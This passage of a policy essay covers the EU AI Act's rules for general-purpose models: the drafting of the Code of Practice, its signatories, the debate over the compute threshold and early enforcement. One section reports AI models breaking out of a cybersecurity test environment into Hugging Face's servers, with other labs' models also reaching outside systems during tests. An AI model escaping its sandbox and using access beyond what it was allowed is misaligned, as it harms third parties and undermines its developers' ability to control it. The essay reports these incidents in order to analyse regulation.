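### How the Code was written

Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but contains little guidance on how to do so. Legislators left the details to codes of practice, which France, Germany and Italy had wanted to use instead of binding rules.

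The AI Office organised the drafting from autumn 2024, with nearly 1,000 participants. One of the four working groups dealt with transparency and copyright, and the other three with systemic risk. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs turned the comments into successive drafts. They could not change the threshold, because the Commission had ruled out changes to the Act's definitions and classification rules. They also missed the legal deadline of 2 May 2025. The Code appeared on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began to apply. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, later confirmed that the Code was adequate, according to the Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

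The Code has three chapters, which *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) describes measure by measure. Under the transparency chapter, providers fill in a standard form about each model, keep every version of the form for ten years and answer requests from downstream companies within 14 days. The copyright chapter requires providers to respect websites' instructions to automated crawlers, avoid listed piracy sites and give rights holders a contact for complaints.

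The safety and security chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk. They have to write a general framework for managing risk and apply it to each model in roughly these steps:

1. Identify the systemic risks the model might pose, and write scenarios of how each could lead to harm.
2. Analyse them. This involves expert interviews and similar research, state-of-the-art evaluations of the model, and estimates of how probable and how severe the harm would be.
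3. Set tiers of risk, with criteria for which levels are acceptable, and compare the model with them.
4. Mitigate the risks, for example by filtering training data or restricting access. If a risk is still unacceptable, the provider must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, improve the safeguards and repeat the assessment.
5. Report to the AI Office, through the framework and a separate report on each model.

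Compute determines who has to go through these steps, but the outcome depends on what the evaluators find. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP might be too dangerous to release, while one trained with ten times as much might pass. The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would face this assessment only if it had high-impact capabilities despite its lower compute, or if the Commission designated it.

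Providers set their own acceptance criteria, which is the weak point. The Code partly compensates by requiring them to give independent external evaluators access to the model, but the Commission admits that external evaluation is still developing and that its methods may be inconsistent at first. Providers must also divide responsibility for risk among their staff in four categories: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. In October 2026 the Commission published a separate report on how to interpret this part of the Code, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*.

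### Who signed, and who did not

Euronews (2025) reported on 1 August that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code of Practice. They included Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, the two companies that France and Germany had tried to protect from binding rules in 2023. The Commission's list of September 2026 has 21 full signatories, including Anthropic. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers, are not on it.

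Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice. According to Euronews, the company thought the Code would hold back innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Meta still had to comply with the Act, whose duties apply whether or not a company signs the Code.

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, saying that it "supports AI safety", according to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. That chapter is written for the most advanced models. xAI declined to sign the transparency and copyright chapters, which apply to every provider, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's duties in those areas.

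One objection to the Code is that it carries too much weight for a voluntary document, especially one not written by elected legislators. Reuters noted that 13 independent experts drew it up. Providers that don't sign must report their own measures to the AI Office and explain why these are sufficient. The Commission suggests comparing those measures with the Code's, and warns that these providers may receive more requests for information and access to their models. Signatories may also get lower fines if they break the law.

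IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, defended the Code as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and as a clear route to compliance. The Commission also stresses that providers can comply in other ways. Signing does not create a legal presumption that a provider complies, so the Commission can still find a signatory in breach. The Commission says companies that don't sign face extra questions because the AI Office knows less about what they are doing.

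This is a good answer to the charge that the Code is a set of binding rules presented as voluntary. It is less convincing about the Code's practical influence, because a company that rejects the Code may still have to explain how its own measures differ from it. Without a code, however, every provider would have to work out for itself what Article 55 requires, and the AI Office would have more discretion in judging the result.

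## The dispute over the threshold and the first enforcement, 2025 to 2026

Even defenders of the 10^25 threshold treat it as an easy first test of which models need a closer look, not as a measure of danger. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, calls such a threshold "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny".

### The case for compute

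The main advantage of a compute threshold is that a provider can estimate compute before there is a model to test. Compute is also a single number, so a provider can tell fairly easily whether the rules apply. Using less compute to stay below the threshold usually means accepting a weaker model. Training a leading model takes specialised chips and many millions of dollars, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies.

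Compute also tracks capability on average. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, show data on 231 language models, in which those trained with more compute were generally better at predicting the next piece of a text. However, useful abilities do not improve smoothly as prediction improves. Early versions of GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic, and the ability appeared suddenly at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Erben and colleagues add that compute predicts average results over many tasks much better than results on any single task. Compute therefore suits the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which compares models in general, but it is a weaker measure if the worry is one particular ability, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon.

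The Commission's Joint Research Centre published the report by Erben and colleagues in October 2025 as one of six outside studies. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) calls it the most technically detailed defence of the EU's threshold. However, Erben and colleagues want to use compute only to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and recommend raising the threshold tenfold, to 10^26 FLOP.

A year earlier, Lennart Heim, one of those authors, had written *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (2024) with Koessler, which recommends compute as an initial filter but warns against using it alone to decide which safeguards a model needs. The Act mostly follows this advice, since a provider whose model is above the threshold chooses its safeguards after assessing the risks. But the duties on cybersecurity and incident reporting apply whatever the assessment finds.

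### Capable models below the threshold

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and reported results comparable to those of leading closed models. V3 uses a "mixture of experts" design, in which only some of the model's parameters work on each token. It has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active at a time, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

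This is a third of the threshold. If the calculation used all 671 billion parameters, the result would be about 6 × 10^25, six times the threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the active parameters, because only those perform operations. Their arithmetic is right, but this method lets a developer change a model's legal status by changing its design. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, also objects that one-dimensional compute thresholds depart from the technological neutrality of the original proposal.

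DeepSeek then built R1, a reasoning model, on top of V3. Erben and colleagues estimate that this later training made up roughly 20% of R1's compute, which would bring the total to about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP. R1 was a large step forward in capability, but it remained well below the threshold even with the extra training.

Defenders of the threshold answer that the Commission can designate such a model under Annex XIII. Erben and colleagues also argue that abilities usually appear first in expensive models, so regulators will have seen them before cheaper models have them. They would lower the threshold only as a last resort, because a lower one would cover many older models. Watching expensive models is a reasonable way to learn about new risks, but it does not make the provider of a cheaper model assess those risks, so the defenders' answer depends heavily on designation.

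It is unclear whether the Commission has ever designated a model below the threshold. Online claims that it has deserve caution unless they rest on a Commission decision. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

Designation would probably not bring ESM3, a biology model that the American company EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, into the Act's upper tier. ESM3 generates proteins, and training it took about 10^24 FLOP. A model of this kind could matter for biological risk. But only general-purpose models can belong in the upper tier, and the Commission's guidelines normally require such a model to generate language, images or video. Lowering the threshold to 10^24 FLOP would not bring ESM3 into the tier either, because it would still fall outside the Act's definition of a general-purpose model.

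### Computation when a model is used

The threshold does not count the operations used to run a model. Developers can now get better answers from a finished model by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts at a problem. Ansari suggests that a capability that would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the model uses more computation when it runs. He concludes that "training compute determines capability" is now false for the most advanced models.

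That conclusion is fair if "determines" means nothing else matters. But compute can still be a useful predictor when other things matter too, and Ansari himself would keep the threshold as a first screen. Erben and colleagues accept that the link between compute and capability has weakened. They say it would no longer hold if developers stopped training larger models and instead improved old ones with little compute, but they saw no sign of this in 2025.

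Evaluators can partly address this problem by giving a model plenty of time and tools during tests. But the Act requires such tests only for models in the upper tier, so a model that stays below the threshold by relying on computation during use may never be tested this way.

### Should the threshold go up or down?

Researchers advising the Commission, rather than companies with an interest in a higher threshold, recommended raising it to 10^26. They thought 10^25 would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that the AI Office could not examine them all properly.

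Using data from the research group Epoch AI, Erben and colleagues projected how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP on three dates between August 2025 and August 2026. Across the three dates, their projections ranged from 25 to 2,007 models. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months, which suggests the true number is nearer the bottom of that range.

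Whether the threshold should be raised or lowered depends on its purpose. The compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. If that rate continued, the compute used to train the largest models grew by a factor of 64 to 125 between December 2023 and December 2026. To keep the same position relative to those models, the threshold would now have to be roughly 10^27 FLOP, so even the proposed 10^26 would be too low.

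Better algorithms, by contrast, reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. The Institute for Law & AI's article cites an estimate that improvements in language-model algorithms are equivalent to doubling compute every nine months. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 16 over the same three years, and a developer could now match the abilities of a 2023 model trained with 10^25 FLOP using about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. A regulator who wanted to cover every model with those abilities would have to lower the threshold.

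The Act's comparison with the most advanced models supports raising the threshold. The case for lowering it assumes that a given ability stays equally dangerous, which Erben and colleagues doubt because society can adapt and develop defences. Their point is more persuasive for some risks than others. Software companies can fix the flaws that a model finds, but defences against a new pathogen may take much longer.

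### Relying on the providers' figures

The AI Office relies mainly on providers to report how much compute they used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that no regulator has an independent technical way to check these figures or detect undisclosed training runs.

Erben and colleagues suggest requiring two estimates, one based on the hardware and one on the model's size and training data. The two methods usually agree to within a factor of two, even when researchers have to guess some of the inputs. The AI Office could investigate models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, although such a model might simply be efficient, as V3 was. Ways to detect undisclosed training runs include whistleblowers and cloud companies' records. Erben and colleagues concede that thorough checking is probably not feasible without new laws or international agreements. Still,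 large training runs involve many employees and suppliers, so reporting a false figure would be risky for a large company.

### Capability and systemic risk in law

Some of the legal objections concern the term "systemic risk" more than the threshold. According to Ansari, the legal critic Carey argues that the term builds uncertainty into the law and leaves private companies to define the most important risks. The Code of Practice partly supports this argument, because providers set their own criteria for acceptable risk. But the uncertainty is mostly about what providers in the upper tier must do, since the threshold makes it fairly clear which providers are in it.

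A second objection is that high-impact capabilities do not prove systemic risk. The Act lets providers argue that, in exceptional cases, a model with these capabilities poses no systemic risk, which would make little sense if the capabilities always implied the risk. A very capable model with few users and no access to other software might be one such case.

The Commission leaves little room for this reading, since it does not accept safeguards as grounds for an exemption. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline from its research service, describes the result: the Act regulates AI systems according to their risks, and general-purpose models "according to their capabilities". The Commission has a practical reason to be strict, because a provider cannot show that its safeguards work without the kind of assessment that the upper tier requires. An exemption based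 on safeguards would let the provider skip that assessment by claiming that they work.

### Other possible triggers

The main alternatives to a compute threshold are benchmark scores, deeper evaluations of what a model can do, and rules based on a company's size or spending.

| Trigger | When the provider knows whether it is covered | Main weakness | Legal certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Misses efficient models | High, if everyone counts in the same way |
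| Benchmark scores | After training | Tests soon become too easy, and developers can train for them | Moderate, until the tests change |
| Capability evaluations | After training, and again when new tools or methods reveal more | Costly, and experts can disagree on the result | Low |
| Company size or spending | At any time, from its accounts | Misses capable models from small companies | High |

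The Commission could supplement compute with benchmarks without a new law, because it can add indicators by delegated act. The Joint Research Centre's six studies include a proposal for identifying high-impact capabilities, and Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI model developers see EU rules become clearer with scientific studies*, thought the studies could shape how the Commission enforces the Act. But a benchmark written into law goes out of date within a year or two, and if the AI Office keeps replacing benchmarks instead, providers can learn little from them about their next models.

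Capability evaluations come closest to measuring what the Act is meant to regulate. But using them as the trigger would be circular, because evaluating the model is one of the duties the trigger is supposed to impose. Every provider would have to do a costly evaluation to find out whether the law required one.

Rules based on a company's spending would avoid arguments about which operations count, and they could cover models that a company uses only internally. But they would burden large companies whose models are unremarkable, and the Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act, because it attaches its duties to models. A compute threshold combined with designation is easier to defend than any of these alone, as long as the Commission designates models and keeps the threshold up to date.

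### The unchanged threshold

In early 2026 the Commission seemed ready to act on the threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. Procedural rules for enforcing the duties on general-purpose models came first. The criteria for systemic risk were a low priority, and it was unclear whether the Commission would work on them at all that year. This order is unfortunate because a higher threshold would leave more models to be judged by those criteria.

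According to Bertuzzi, experts and several EU governments had urged the Commission by April to update the threshold. Bertuzzi saw a conflict between adapting the law to new technology and keeping it predictable. In September, Ansari still gave 10^25 FLOP as the threshold in force.

The EU amended the Act in 2026 through a package known as the Digital Omnibus. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the package postponed the rules for certain high-risk systems until December 2027, and for those built into regulated products until August 2028. It did not delay enforcement against the makers of general-purpose models. The rules on high-risk uses, which were the core of the Commission's 2021 proposal, will therefore take effect after the model rules that legislators added in 2023.

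### The first enforcement steps

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes this as the end of the grace period.

On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. They were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents GPAI providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were not so simple. According to Mätzler, the AI Office had been very cooperative until August and now expected companies to have their documents ready. It also asked providers of models with systemic risk about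 their duties under Article 55, so the threshold already affects which questions a provider receives.

The requests went to dozens of companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Virkkunen told Euractiv that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The AI Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and downstream companies, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. The office's capacity matters to the threshold debate because the main argument for 10^26 is that a regulator can examine only a limited number of models well.

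### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, shortly before the powers took effect, two OpenAI models broke out of the environment where the company was testing their cybersecurity skills. They gained access to servers of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share models and datasets. Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing* quotes OpenAI as calling it "an unprecedented cyber incident". OpenAI informed the AI Office and the public. Anthropic and Google later disclosed that their models had also reached other companies' systems during tests.

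According to OpenAI's technical report, a research model used only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role. This creates a legal problem because Article 2(8) generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may still cover models that a company never releases. The recitals offer some support for this view, since they exclude a model used for purely internal processes only if it is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. A research model that helps to build a company's next commercial model could fail the first condition.

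Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that similar incidents in future may fall outside the duty. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI filed no formal report on a later security incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. The case showed how uncertain the duty is, since the Act requires reports of "serious incidents" but is not entirely clear about how serious they must be.

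The Hugging Face incident is mixed evidence on the compute threshold. OpenAI was already among the companies the upper tier was meant to cover, so regulators using the threshold would not have focused on the wrong developer. But moving it to 10^26 or 10^24 would not have settled whether the Act applied, because many of the Act's duties depend on a model reaching the market. Regulators can use compute to identify a potentially dangerous model before release, but a model that can break into another company's servers during a test can also do harm before release.

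In October, Virkkunen told a summit in Dublin that the AI Office had asked for information on security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked requests sent to OpenAI and Anthropic to the summer's incidents. According to a summary of that report in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had found the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. It is unclear whether these requests were separate from those of August. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) calls the matter an investigation, but a request for information does not mean that the Commission has found a breach.

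Legislators had fixed the start of enforcement two years earlier, so the incidents probably influenced what the AI Office asked about more than whether it asked. The incidents had less effect on the law itself. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that in September, when legal experts were already questioning how far the Act reached, the EU still maintained that its existing rules gave regulators the tools they needed. Whether those rules are enough for models that never leave the laboratory will depend on how broadly the Court of Justice reads the exemption for testing.
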